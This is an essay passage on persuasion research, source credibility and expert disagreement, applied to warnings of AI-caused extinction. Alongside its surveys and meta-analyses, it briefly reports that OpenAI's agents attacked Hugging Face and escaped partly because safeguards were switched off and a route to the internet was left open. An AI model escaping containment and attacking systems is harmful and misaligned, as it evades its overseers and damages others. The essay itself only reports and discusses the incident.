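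Sperber (2013) answered in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant* that speakers are honest largely because they expect listeners to check, just as a shop's guards may prevent theft even if they rarely catch a thief. Lie-detection experiments also remove most of the information that people normally use, since participants typically watch short clips of strangers and can't check the story or ask anyone else. A speaker's manner is a poor guide to honesty, as Sperber and his colleagues had already accepted, so viewers learn very little about an AI executive's honesty from how sincere the executive looks on television.

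Truth-default theory, developed by the communication researcher Timothy Levine, holds that people normally believe what others tell them without considering whether it might be false. He thinks this works well because most people are honest most of the time. If nine statements in ten are honest, someone who believes every statement will be right 90% of the time, even without detecting any lies. People become suspicious only when something prompts them to, such as an obvious motive to deceive, a contradiction, or a warning from a third party. Levine and his colleagues found that people usually discover lies afterwards, from other evidence or a confession.

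The psychologist Daniel Gilbert had earlier claimed that people automatically believe a statement in order to understand it, and reject it only afterwards. In one of his experiments, participants read supposed translations of Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that the statement was true or false. When something distracted them from the signal, they tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that participants had no reason to care what a Monishna is. When Uri Hasson and two colleagues repeated the procedure in 2005 with statements that would be informative if false, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic belief disappeared.

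Sperber and colleagues also ask how people could recognize a reason for suspicion if they weren't already looking for one. This question also applies to Levine's theory. He can answer that people only need to notice obvious contradictions or motives, which doesn't require constantly searching for them. The two sides still disagree about how much people monitor in the background, but this makes little difference to warnings of AI catastrophe. Many of the people giving these warnings have visible motives, and other people publicly contradict them, so truth-default theory would also expect listeners to become suspicious.

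The effect of repetition is harder to reconcile with vigilance. In 1977, Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino had students rate the truth of plausible statements in three sessions, two weeks apart. Their ratings rose for statements they had seen before, whether the statements were true or false. Later researchers found the same effect even when people knew the right answer, and even when they had been told not to trust the source.

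Defenders of vigilance can reply that familiarity is often a useful clue. If most of what people hear is true, a statement they remember hearing is more likely to be true than one they don't. The effect is also usually modest, and most experiments used trivia that participants had no reason to examine. But this defense fails when all the repetitions come from one source. Someone who has seen Hinton's figure of 10% in twenty headlines has still heard only one estimate, so by Bayes' rule the last nineteen should not have made it more credible.

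## How much difference does the messenger make?

According to all four accounts, some messengers are more persuasive than others, but no single experiment can show how large the difference usually is. Even within the Yale experiment, the difference varied widely from one article to the next. A meta-analysis averages the results of many experiments, and can also compare groups of experiments to find where the difference is larger or smaller.

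### The average effect

An early meta-analysis gives a figure that is easy to misread. Wilson and Sherrell (1993), in *Source effects in communication and persuasion research*, reported that the choice of source explained 9% of the variance in persuasion on average, and 16% when researchers compared an expert with a non-expert. Variance measures how much people's answers differ from one another, so 9% sounds like very little. But the square root of explained variance is the correlation r, which converts to d when the two groups are the same size:

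r = √0.09 = 0.30

d = 2r / √(1 − r²) = 0.60 / √0.91 = 0.63

The 16% of variance explained by expertise is equivalent to an r of 0.40 and a d of 0.87. If answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 20, the two effects are gaps of about 13 and 17 points between the sources, which would be large for a change in the source's name.

Both figures are almost certainly too high, because the 9% is an average "among studies reporting significant findings". Suppose the true effect is d = 0.35, and many researchers test it with 20 people per source. By chance, some will find almost no difference and others will find twice the true difference. With groups this small, a difference must reach about 0.64 to be significant, so only about one experiment in five will have a significant result. The average effect in those experiments will be about 0.8, more than double the true effect. Explained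 variance also has no sign, so an experiment in which the non-expert was much more persuasive would also have a high percentage of variance explained.

In a later meta-analysis, *The Effects of Source Credibility in the Presence or Absence of Prior Attitudes*, Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel (2010) analyzed 53 datasets from 4,502 people. They included results whether or not they were significant, and searched for unpublished work. Right after the message, the credible source was more persuasive than the less credible one by d = 0.35 if all the experiments measured one common effect, and by 0.42 if the effect could differ between experiments. That is 3% to 4% of the variance, or 7 to 8 points on the 100-point scale. The gap had shrunk to a little over 0.2 when experimenters measured opinions again, on average about two weeks later.

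The effect differs between experiments. Results ran from −0.18, where the less credible source did slightly better, to 1.62. Some of this spread is chance, but the estimated variance between experiments implies that most true effects lie between zero and about 0.9. The four articles in the Yale experiment alone cover nearly all of that range, with effects of 0.03 for movie theaters, 0.38 for antihistamines, 0.45 for steel and 0.83 for submarines.

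Even an effect of 0.35 may be more than a campaigner could expect from choosing a better messenger. Kumkale and colleagues included only experiments in which participants saw one source as more credible, and left out two reports in which they did not. They also compared credible sources with distrusted ones, while most campaigners choose between messengers who differ less in credibility.

### People who already have an opinion

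Kumkale and colleagues mainly wanted to settle a dispute about the elaboration likelihood model, which predicts that the source matters most to people who are unable or unwilling to weigh the arguments. In 1993, Mark Hamilton, John Hunter and Franklin Boster argued that the shortcuts in this model work only when people form a new opinion, not when they change an old one. Petty and his colleagues replied that already having an opinion should make no difference.

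To test this, two coders sorted the experiments by topic. They assumed that participants already had opinions on subjects such as abortion, gun control or the benefits of toothbrushing, and had none on a fictitious product or on peace talks between two unfamiliar countries. They also recorded how much participants probably knew about the subject, whether they received the message more than once, and whether it concerned their immediate interests, all of which should affect how well people can weigh a message or how much they want to. The table shows the effect of source credibility right after the message, with the number of data sets in parentheses.

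| | No prior opinion | Prior opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Little or moderate knowledge | 0.75 (16) | 0.33 (15) |
| High knowledge | 0.46 (8) | 0.24 (14) |
| Message given once | 0.78 (10) | 0.27 (29) |
| Message repeated | 0.53 (14) | no experiments |
| Low personal relevance | 0.62 (22) | 0.31 (18) |
| High personal relevance | 0.73 (2) | 0.33 (10) |

The source mattered most to people who had no opinion and little else to base one on. Among people without an opinion, greater knowledge significantly reduced the source's effect, from 0.75 to 0.46, and repeating the message probably reduced it too (p < .06). Among people who already had an opinion, the effect was small however much they knew. Kumkale and colleagues concluded that the pattern the model predicts appears only when people lack a prior opinion and cannot form one from the message. They also rejected the claim that people use the source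 as a shortcut only when forming new opinions, because it still had some effect on those who already had one.

One part of this conclusion, that knowledge reduces the source's effect more among people without a prior opinion, is weaker than it looks. The reduction was 0.29 among people without an opinion and 0.09 among people with one. One of these results was significant and the other was not, but as with Chaiken's first experiment, that doesn't show that the two differ. Judging by the published confidence intervals, the difference could easily be chance (p ≈ .18). The conclusion that prior opinions reduce the source's effect is much safer. Among experiments that gave the message only once, the effect was 0.78 without a prior opinion and 0.27 with one, a gap that is very unlikely to be chance (p < .0001).

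The results for personal relevance fit poorly with the elaboration likelihood model, which predicts that the effect of the source shrinks as relevance rises. The effect did shrink in the Missouri experiment, but not in the meta-analysis, either for people with a prior opinion or for those without one. Only two data sets combined high relevance with no prior opinion, but the comparison among people with opinions used 28 data sets.

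These comparisons are also between separate experiments. Nobody randomly assigned participants to have opinions, and the experiments on fictitious products differ from those on capital punishment in many other ways. Of the 14 data sets in which people had both an opinion and high knowledge, 8 come from one dissertation that McCroskey completed in 1966. If something unusual about his speakers or students made the source matter less, it would lower the average for the whole group.

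The finding does not favor the shortcut account over epistemic vigilance, because a similar pattern follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose a warning has a likelihood ratio of 4 when it comes from a credible speaker and 1.25 when it comes from a doubtful one. A listener who begins at 50% will end at 80% after hearing the credible speaker and 56% after the doubtful one, a gap of 24 points. The gap is 11 points for a listener who begins at 5% and less than 3 for one who begins at 95%. All three listeners treat the speakers in the same way, but the speaker makes the most difference to the undecided one. Kumkale and colleagues preferred the shortcut explanation because the effect also faded fastest among people who had neither an opinion nor much knowledge.

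### Do people already have opinions about AI catastrophe?

A better messenger would move people by perhaps 5 or 6 points on the 100-point scale if most of them have made up their minds about AI catastrophe, but might move them by 15 if they have not, so it matters what counts as having an opinion.

Surveys such as Pew's 2025 survey show that many Americans have feelings about AI in daily life, but someone who worries about chatbots and homework may never have considered whether AI could kill everyone. Kumkale and colleagues similarly distinguish a general area from a particular object, since people may know a lot about cell phones and still have no opinion of a new brand. By this reasoning, the messenger should matter more for a specific proposal few people have heard of, such as Amodei's speed limits on recursive self-improvement, than for the claim that AI is worrying.

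People could still rely on general feelings about AI in place of a specific opinion. A person who dislikes AI companies might immediately reject Amodei's proposal without having a settled view on speed limits. The coders could not detect this because they inferred opinions from topics instead of asking participants.

How firmly people hold an opinion probably matters too. Kumkale and colleagues suggest that people who distrust their own opinions may give more weight to new information. Many people who say that extinction from AI is unlikely may be unsure of that view, since they have no experience to base it on. They might respond to a respected scientist much as people with no opinion do.

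The messenger may also matter more when the message gives few reasons. Kumkale and colleagues expect a credible source to help when a message contains almost no evidence or argument, even if its audience is able and willing to think about it. The 2023 statement on extinction was one sentence long and gave no reasons, so readers had little to judge it by except who had signed it. Yudkowsky and Soares's book contains several hundred pages of argument, so their names should matter less to anyone who finishes it, though they may well affect who decides to read it.

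### When a less credible source does just as well

The most extensive narrative review of the field, Pornpitakpan's *The Persuasiveness of Source Credibility* (2004), covers five decades of experiments. Pornpitakpan found that highly credible sources are generally more persuasive, but that credibility can be a liability under certain conditions. She groups these conditions by whether they concern the source, the message, the channel, the receiver or the "destination", the kind of effect the speaker wants, such as an immediate change of opinion or a later change of behavior. Researchers have studied the message and receiver conditions most.

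In 1978, Brian Sternthal, Ruby Dholakia and Clark Leavitt reported that a highly credible speaker was more persuasive to opponents of a consumer protection bill, but a moderately credible one was more persuasive to its supporters. They proposed that supporters feel their case is well represented when the speaker is highly credible. When the speaker is less credible, they think of more arguments of their own, which strengthen their opinion. A Nobel laureate's warning may therefore do little to strengthen the views of people at a rally who are already afraid of AI.

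Good evidence may also reduce a less credible speaker's disadvantage. McCroskey's dissertation compared speeches with and without evidence on capital punishment and federal control of education. In the figures that Kumkale and colleagues took from it, the credible speaker's advantage averaged about 0.2 with evidence and 0.35 without. That difference is small enough to be chance, but most theories would predict a difference in that direction. On one topic in one experiment, the less credible speaker did slightly better than the credible one when both used evidence.

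Studies disagree about whether it matters when people learn the source. In an older experiment with 248 people, naming a distrusted source before the message made it less persuasive than giving no source at all. Naming a source afterwards made no difference, whether it was trusted or distrusted. This would support Hovland and Weiss's guess that distrusted sources reduce persuasion more than trusted ones add to it. It would also mean that a disliked campaigner could avoid being less persuasive by letting people read the argument first. But Hovland and Weiss named their sources at the end of each article and still found a difference. The meta-analysis also includes experiments that tried both orders, and in most of them the source mattered at least as much when it was named last. In one, the effect was 0.82 when the name came after the message and 0.64 when it came before, with 40 people in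 each condition. Tormala and his colleagues found that naming a credible source after a weak argument can even strengthen readers' doubts.

### Finding a message credible and believing it

People can rate a warning as credible without changing their minds about the danger. A reader might describe an article by Hinton as believable, well informed and sincere, and put the chance of extinction at 5% both before and after reading it. Researchers who measure only credibility ratings will tend to overstate how much the messenger affects beliefs about the danger.

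*Factors Associated with Information Credibility Perceptions* (Ou and Ho, 2024), the largest recent meta-analysis, combined 85 studies, with 37,616 participants in total, that asked how credible people found a piece of information. The information's perceived credibility correlated with the credibility of its source at r = .42, with the source's expertise at .26, and with the quality of the arguments at .47. It had almost no correlation with people's own knowledge of the topic.

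Much of this comes from surveys, in which participants rate both the source and the information. People who give generous ratings will rate both highly, and people who like what an article says may think better of its author as a result. Experiments avoid these problems because the researcher assigns the source. Ou and Ho found much smaller correlations in experiments:

| Factor | Surveys | Experiments | Experiments, converted to d |
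|---|---|---|---|
| Source credibility | .49 | .26 | 0.54 |
| Source expertise | .31 | .13 | 0.26 |
| Argument quality | .59 | .23 | 0.47 |

An r of .13 corresponds to less than 2% of the variance, far below the 16% that Wilson and Sherrell reported for expertise. The two figures measure different outcomes, so the gap between them does not show how much of the 16% came from leaving out non-significant results. Still, a source's expertise should normally affect how credible people find a text at least as much as it affects what they believe about the world.

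The topic may matter as well. Source credibility correlated at .64 with the credibility of health information (three studies) but only .24 with that of scientific information (two studies). Two studies are too few to conclude much about science, let alone about AI.

*When Do Sources Persuade?* tested whether people who trust a news outlet more are also more persuaded by it. Real outlets differ in much more than their credibility, so the researchers invented one and described it to some participants as more credible than to others. Participants then read opinion pieces under its name. The descriptions changed how much people trusted the outlet, but had no detectable effect on how persuasive its articles were about a relatively nonpartisan issue. This surprised the researchers. It also does not fit easily with the larger effects that Kumkale and colleagues found among people without opinions,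 since people are less likely to have firm views on issues the parties don't fight over. One experiment cannot overturn an average of 53 data sets, but most of those are decades old, and few used an invented source to isolate credibility.

It is better to measure trust in a source and belief in its claim in the same people. *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* (van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues, 2025) did this in three experiments, in which participants read articles where a critic disputed a scientist's claim. The experiments varied whether the critic had expertise in the subject and whether the critic had a conflict of interest. However, each experiment had only 105 to 110 participants. A comparison of two halves of such a sample has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.55 standard deviations, which is well above the average effect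 of a source on opinions.

Credibility can also result from agreement rather than cause it. Andrews, Walter and Atad (2025), in *Should We Retire the Concept of Source Credibility?*, ran two experiments on this problem, one with an expert source (474 participants) and one with a non-expert (411). In both, they varied whether participants learned the source's position on a scientific topic before or after its qualifications. People who learn the position first already know whether they agree with the source when they judge its qualifications, and this can influence their judgment.

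Andrews and colleagues examined perceived expertise and trustworthiness separately. They conclude that credibility is useful in some conditions and not in others, which qualifies the idea that credible sources can communicate effectively about topics on which people's values differ. Their design also bears on how to interpret polls about people who warn about AI. Many people know that Yudkowsky predicts extinction before they know anything else about him. If those who agree with him also rate him as more credible, their ratings may reflect only that agreement. Ratings of a little-known researcher whose job title appears before the warning would be better evidence that credibility came before agreement.

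### Tests with messages about AI

Very few experiments have kept a message about AI the same and changed only the messenger. In one, on AI's environmental impact, attributing the message to a scientist or a journalist made minimal difference. This fits the meta-analyses fairly well, since scientists and journalists are much closer in credibility than Oppenheimer and *Pravda*. But claims about data centers' electricity and water use are also easier to check than claims about extinction.

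The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, has tested messages about extinction itself, using articles and videos that differed in both speaker and content. If a video of a famous scientist raised concern more than an article by an unknown author, the cause could have been the scientist, the arguments or the video format. To separate these effects, a researcher would have to have each speaker present each set of arguments in the same format.

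Even a well-designed test could miss an effect, because people disagree about which AI messengers are credible. Suppose that everyone is more persuaded by the speaker they find more credible, with d = 0.35, but that 70% of the audience prefers Hinton and 30% prefers LeCun. The effects partly cancel, and Hinton's average advantage is only

0.35 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.14

If half the audience trusted one messenger more and half trusted the other, the average difference would be zero even though the messenger mattered to everyone. A researcher would need about 1,600 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.14. Asking people beforehand whom they trust would require fewer participants, because the researcher could then compare responses to the messenger each person finds more credible with responses to the one they find less credible.

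## Who counts as an expert on AI catastrophe?

Most credibility experiments use a source whose expertise nobody disputes. Expertise on AI catastrophe is harder to establish because no university awards a degree in the subject and nobody has observed such a catastrophe. Two people can agree that Hinton and LeCun both know a great deal about neural networks but disagree about whether that knowledge qualifies them to judge the risk. Their values may affect which scientist they prefer, as cultural cognition predicts, but even people with the same values would find it hard to decide who counts as an expert.

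### What an expert would need to know

A prediction that AI will kill everyone combines several claims. Companies must build machines far more capable than people. Those machines must act against human interests in spite of their training. Companies and governments must fail to stop them, and the machines must be physically able to kill everyone. Suppose one person gives these steps chances of 0.8, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, each on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. The chance of extinction is then

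0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.10

A second person accepts the first two numbers but thinks that institutions would stop the machines nine times in ten, and that physical obstacles would defeat nine in ten of the rest:

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.004

Their estimates differ by a factor of 25, although they agree completely about the technology.

People who build AI models know most about the first step. They have used models that the public hasn't seen, and they know how often training produces behavior that nobody intended. This is a better reason to believe them than the popular one, which Senator Bernie Sanders gave when he told *Newsnight* that you would have to be a "moron" not to listen when the experts themselves give such warnings (Ball, 2026, *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*).

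Unlike most engineers, safety researchers study the second step directly. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) quotes a 2017 interview in which Amodei named one of them, Paul Christiano, among those who had done most "to promote clear thinking about the problem". *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Christiano said he now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

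Forecasters claim a more general skill. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 82,000 predictions from 284 political experts over two decades and found that specialists did little better than well-informed people from other fields. He later identified "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit he helped found, now asks superforecasters and AI specialists the same questions.

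Social scientists can say more about how institutions would respond. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, argues that people who design rules around a "future fantasy" overlook who has power now. Philosophers took up the subject early, and Nick Bostrom set out the danger in *Superintelligence* in 2014, when no company had a system like today's chatbots. Computer scientists have also argued from the history of technology. In 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that factories took decades to reorganize around electricity, and they expect AI to spread slowly enough for societies to adapt.

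### Do the builders know best?

Ball, a science writer, accepts that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere but denies that their jobs make them authorities on extinction. When CNN asked Coxon how AI could kill everyone, he pointed to the recent attack by OpenAI's agents. Ball replies that he could have told the same story himself, since it took no inside knowledge. He also complains that nobody asked how Hubinger arrived at his figure of more than 10%. As another example, he cites the forecast by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that AI could eliminate all disease in about a decade. Ball says that people who develop drugs find this hard to take seriously.

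Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, objects to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". Her complaint, according to an essay in Prospect, is that journalists too readily believe people in the industry, whether they promise wonders or predict doom, and ignore critics or treat them as token skeptics. Bender wants "many different kinds of expertise" to count.

The four-step calculation supports much of this. A builder has no special knowledge of how governments would react or how hard it is to kill eight billion people. But the standfirst of Ball's article also claims that working in the industry makes people less reliable, which would require evidence that outsiders predict better. Ball says most of the industry's predictions have been wrong, and Prospect reports that some researchers in the 1950s expected machines with human-like thought within a couple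 of decades. That shows insiders can be badly wrong, but not how outsiders would have done.

Ball's own argument also relies on technical knowledge. He cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who pointed out that OpenAI's agents had escaped partly because engineers had switched off the usual safeguards and accidentally left a route to the internet. Few linguists or historians could have worked that out. If Coxon's argument requires no inside knowledge, his job is no reason to believe or reject it.

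### Goldman's test

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how laypeople can choose between two rival experts when they cannot judge the subject themselves. Persuasion researchers use "expertise" for what an audience perceives, but Goldman uses it for a large stock of true beliefs and the skill to answer new questions. He also allows a weaker sense, in which an expert knows the existing evidence and what leading researchers think of it. Yudkowsky and LeCun could both be experts on AI catastrophe in the weaker sense, but not in the stronger one, because at most one of them can be largely right about it.

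Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use to judge between rival experts: their arguments, their interests and biases, their track records, agreement from other experts, and other experts' appraisals of them.

Laypeople usually can't check the technical claims in an argument, but they can see whether each expert answers the other's objections. If one answers every objection and the other repeatedly fails to, the first probably knows more. Goldman calls this indirect justification, because the layperson is judging the speaker's command of the subject instead of the conclusion. A viewer would need to see a long debate between Hinton and LeCun to judge them this way, and television interviews rarely provide one. Goldman also cautions that a quick, polished reply may only reflect practice.

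Credentials are one kind of appraisal by other experts. Goldman treats a credential as a sign that established experts approve of someone's methods and basic knowledge of a field. The Turing Award that Hinton, Bengio and LeCun share is a sign that all three understand neural networks. It can't help a layperson decide which of them is right about the danger, because it went to people on both sides of that question.

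Laypeople can easily find evidence about experts' interests, but it is most useful when only one of the rival experts has something to gain. In debates about AI catastrophe, both sides often do. Goldman is more concerned about a bias that affects a whole field, because it makes agreement within the field misleading. Career choices can bias AI fields in either direction, since people who already fear AI are more likely to become safety researchers, while people who fear it greatly may avoid building it.

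*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) is more pessimistic, concluding from cases like these that Goldman's approach won't reliably lead a layperson to a better justified judgment. Researchers have collected data on Goldman's other two kinds of evidence, agreement and track record.

### How much do AI researchers agree?

When experts agree, for example by signing a joint warning, their agreement adds little evidence if they all rely on the same source. Goldman shows that this also applies to people who don't follow an expert blindly. Someone who agrees with Hinton only 40% of the time adds no support to his view if they are just as likely to agree when he is wrong as when he is right. When experts are divided, a small group who reached their views independently can provide stronger evidence than a large group who follow the same leaders.

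Katja Grace and her colleagues at the research group AI Impacts ran the largest recent survey on extinction. They collected the answers in December 2024 and published the survey in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), they invited 19,874 people who had published in 2023 at five leading AI conferences or in one journal. Only 2,052 (10%) replied, and 1,580 remained after the researchers removed people they had invited by mistake.

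In the survey's main question, respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the 2023 edition.

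News reports often describe the outcome only as extinction, but a researcher who expects people to live comfortably in a world that machines control could also give a high number. The question has no deadline, while Hubinger's estimate covers the next decade.

The low response rate could distort the result substantially. If researchers who would give at least 10% were twice as likely to reply as the others, their true share would be about 34%, not 51%. If they were half as likely, it would be about 68%. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the method as stronger than usual for surveys of AI researchers, and notes that a larger survey had a response rate of only 4%. People at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less.

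Another result raises doubts about the respondents' ability as forecasters. Grace and her colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and respondents collectively gave a 50% chance by 2042. Asked when every occupation could be automated, they gave a 50% chance by 2098. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be fairly close, but the change in wording moved the forecast by 56 years.

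People draw opposite conclusions from these surveys. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites an earlier edition, along with statements by scientists and executives, as evidence of a "broad consensus" that catastrophe from AI is a significant threat. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, the commentator Hanania concludes from the newest edition that the field can't agree on anything. In that edition, a quarter of respondents put the risk at 1% or less and a quarter put it at 25% or more. These answers show a consensus only if a 1% chance of catastrophe counts as significant, which may be a reasonable view but is not a finding of the survey.

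Alexander uses the same survey to argue that researchers outside the big companies are just as concerned as those inside. Most respondents were academics, so the survey does show that concern is common outside the companies, but too few company researchers took part to show that the two groups are equally concerned. The nonprofit Palisade Research published interviews with twelve current and former employees of leading laboratories, one of whom compared humanity's chances to a coin toss. But Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade found them through its own contacts and acknowledges that they are unrepresentative, so the interviews can't show how common concern is among company researchers.

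Other surveys give very different impressions because they ask different questions. In a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern, according to Portfolio. A researcher could give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about deepfakes this year. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes within five years, but a loss of over $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers about the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. Three mathematics professors put it at 60% to 80%, some researchers thought the evidence very weak, and others said nobody knows enough to give a number, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig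 AI-katastrof*.

### Specialists and superforecasters

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which superforecasters and specialists estimated the likelihood of threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another. The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12% and about 2%. The gap between the two groups hardly narrowed over months of discussion.

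Each group can plausibly explain why the other is wrong. Superforecasters can say that specialists chose their field because they found the danger compelling, and that dramatic predictions usually fail. Specialists can say that superforecasters learned their skill by predicting elections and wars, where the past is a good guide, and that the past is a poor guide to machines smarter than people.

In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI system would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Superforecasters now expect faster progress than experts do on at least one measure. If they still think extinction is much less likely than experts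 do, expecting slower progress can't be the whole reason.

Experts also disagree about many questions besides extinction. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the rest. The great majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI laboratories say is imminent. A layperson who defers to "the experts" will therefore expect quite different things depending on whether those experts are the panel or the executives.

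### Track records without a catastrophe

Goldman thinks past predictions may be a layperson's best evidence of expertise. In his example, only a specialist can now say whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but on that day anyone in the city can look up and check. Someone whose predictions repeatedly pass such checks must know something that other people don't.

No one can build up a record of this kind on human extinction, and if humanity survives, a forecaster who said 10% may still have been right. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that the true risk over the next decade is 10% or 0.1%. After ten years of survival, her confidence in the higher figure should be

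(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.999) = 0.47

She has learned almost nothing from a decade without a catastrophe. Bolder forecasts are easier to test. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk at 70% within three years. If those years passed without a catastrophe, the same calculation would reduce her confidence in that figure from 50% to 23%. But Williams assumed no regulation or coordinated slowdown, so his forecast will go untested if either happens.

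Related predictions can be checked, such as how well models will score on a test, how soon they will automate a kind of work, or whether they will break out of a restricted environment. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI specialists gave 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Both estimates were too low, but the specialists' was closer, which is a counterexample to the idea that people close to AI always exaggerate.

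The institute found no clear relation between people's accuracy on short-term questions and how likely they thought extinction was, so accuracy on those questions doesn't show that the specialists are right about extinction. A good record on questions about mathematics contests bears mainly on the first of the four steps, whether companies will build very capable machines.

In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi doubts that experts' judgments under uncertainty are much better than novices'. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein reached a more limited conclusion in 2009, agreeing that people can develop reliable intuitions where events follow regular patterns and feedback comes quickly. AI engineers have both conditions when they train a model, since they soon find out whether a change worked, but they have neither when they estimate the chance of extinction.

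### False alarms

People may stop heeding warnings after too many false alarms, which is known as the "cry wolf" effect. Most of the evidence on it concerns the weather, and it is mixed. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter studied American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that tornadoes killed and injured more people where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths. The study was observational, but it controlled for other differences between the tornadoes.

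Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found a different result for hurricanes. They surveyed South Carolina residents after two hurricanes in 1996 had threatened the coast and then struck elsewhere. The first false alarm had little effect on whether people evacuated the second time, possibly because residents could follow the storm on television and see why officials had been worried.

In a 2015 experiment, Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn asked participants to decide whether to salt a town's roads, with advice from a computer program that sometimes predicted ice when none came. Slightly reducing the false alarms made no significant difference to how often participants followed the advice. Telling them the probability of freezing helped more. On this evidence, people who warn about AI should state a probability, since a listener who hears "10%" has less reason to feel deceived when nothing happens.

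AI has had at least one apparent false alarm, which critics still bring up. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, then released it that November after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. Warnings of extinction are harder to count as false alarms because their deadlines are usually years away or missing. This protects the records of the people who make them, but also keeps those people from earning trust.

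Near misses can raise or lower concern. Robin Dillon, Catherine Tinsley and Matthew Cronin found that people prepared less for a hurricane when they saw an earlier near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and more when they saw it as one that almost happened. The attack on Hugging Face can be read both ways. Coxon treats it as a sign of what a more capable system could do, while Mitchell treats it as an ordinary security failure at one company.

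### What audiences do when experts disagree

In a Politico poll of about 2,100 American adults on September 13–15, 2026, 63% said there was a real risk that AI would destroy humanity. Kommersant breaks this down into 17% who thought it almost certain, 20% who thought the risk significant and 26% who thought it moderate. So most people had not dismissed the danger, even though experts were arguing about it in public. But the poll had no comparison group that hadn't heard the argument, so it can't show whether the argument made people more or less worried.

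Experiments on other subjects have found effects in both directions. Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen gave about 1,000 Americans different figures for the share of scientists who agreed about an environmental problem, and even a small dissenting minority reduced support for action on it. By contrast, the economist Kip Viscusi found that people who received two conflicting estimates of a risk gave too much weight to the higher one. The results may differ because the questions did, since a person can find the higher estimate alarming and still think it is too early to pass a law.

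Disagreement can also make experts less credible. Michael Smithson found in 1999 that people preferred two sources who gave the same vague answer to two who gave precise but conflicting answers, and considered the conflicting pair less credible. If that holds for AI, Hinton and LeCun each lose some credibility whenever they disagree in public, regardless of who has the better case. Two scientists who agreed that the risk is "somewhere between 1% and 20%" might be more convincing than one who said 1% and another who said 20%.

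Journalists can make a dispute look more even than it is by quoting one expert from each side. In experiments published in 2016, Derek Koehler showed participants how many experts took each side of various questions. When he added a comment from one expert on each side, participants distinguished less clearly between questions on which experts mostly agreed and those on which experts were split, even though they could still see the numbers.

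People also differ in how they explain disagreements among experts. Nathan Dieckmann and his colleagues asked Americans about disputes over 56 forecasts in seven fields. Those who had little education, or who said they knew little about the topic, tended to blame the experts' incompetence. Those who said they knew a lot were more likely to suspect financial or ideological bias. The most educated more often thought the subject was too complex or too random to predict. An argument between Hinton and LeCun could therefore lead one viewer to doubt their ability, another to doubt their honesty, and a third to doubt that anyone can know.

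## Do people doubt the ability of AI warners or their intentions?

Surveys suggest that most people trust the ability of scientists, including AI scientists, but are less sure of their intentions. It is harder to tell how these opinions affect people's responses to warnings, because the same reason can lead someone both to distrust AI developers and to fear AI.

### Friend or foe

In 2002, Susan Fiske, Amy Cuddy, Peter Glick and Jun Xu set out the stereotype content model, which describes how people see social groups along two dimensions, warmth (perceived good intentions) and competence (perceived ability to act on them). People tend to see high-status groups as competent, and groups that compete with their own as cold.

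Each combination of perceived warmth and competence tends to produce a different emotion. People admire groups they see as both warm and competent, often including their own, and feel contempt for groups they see as neither. They pity groups they see as warm but not competent, which is how many people see the elderly. They envy groups they see as competent but cold, such as the rich, and may both respect and resent them.

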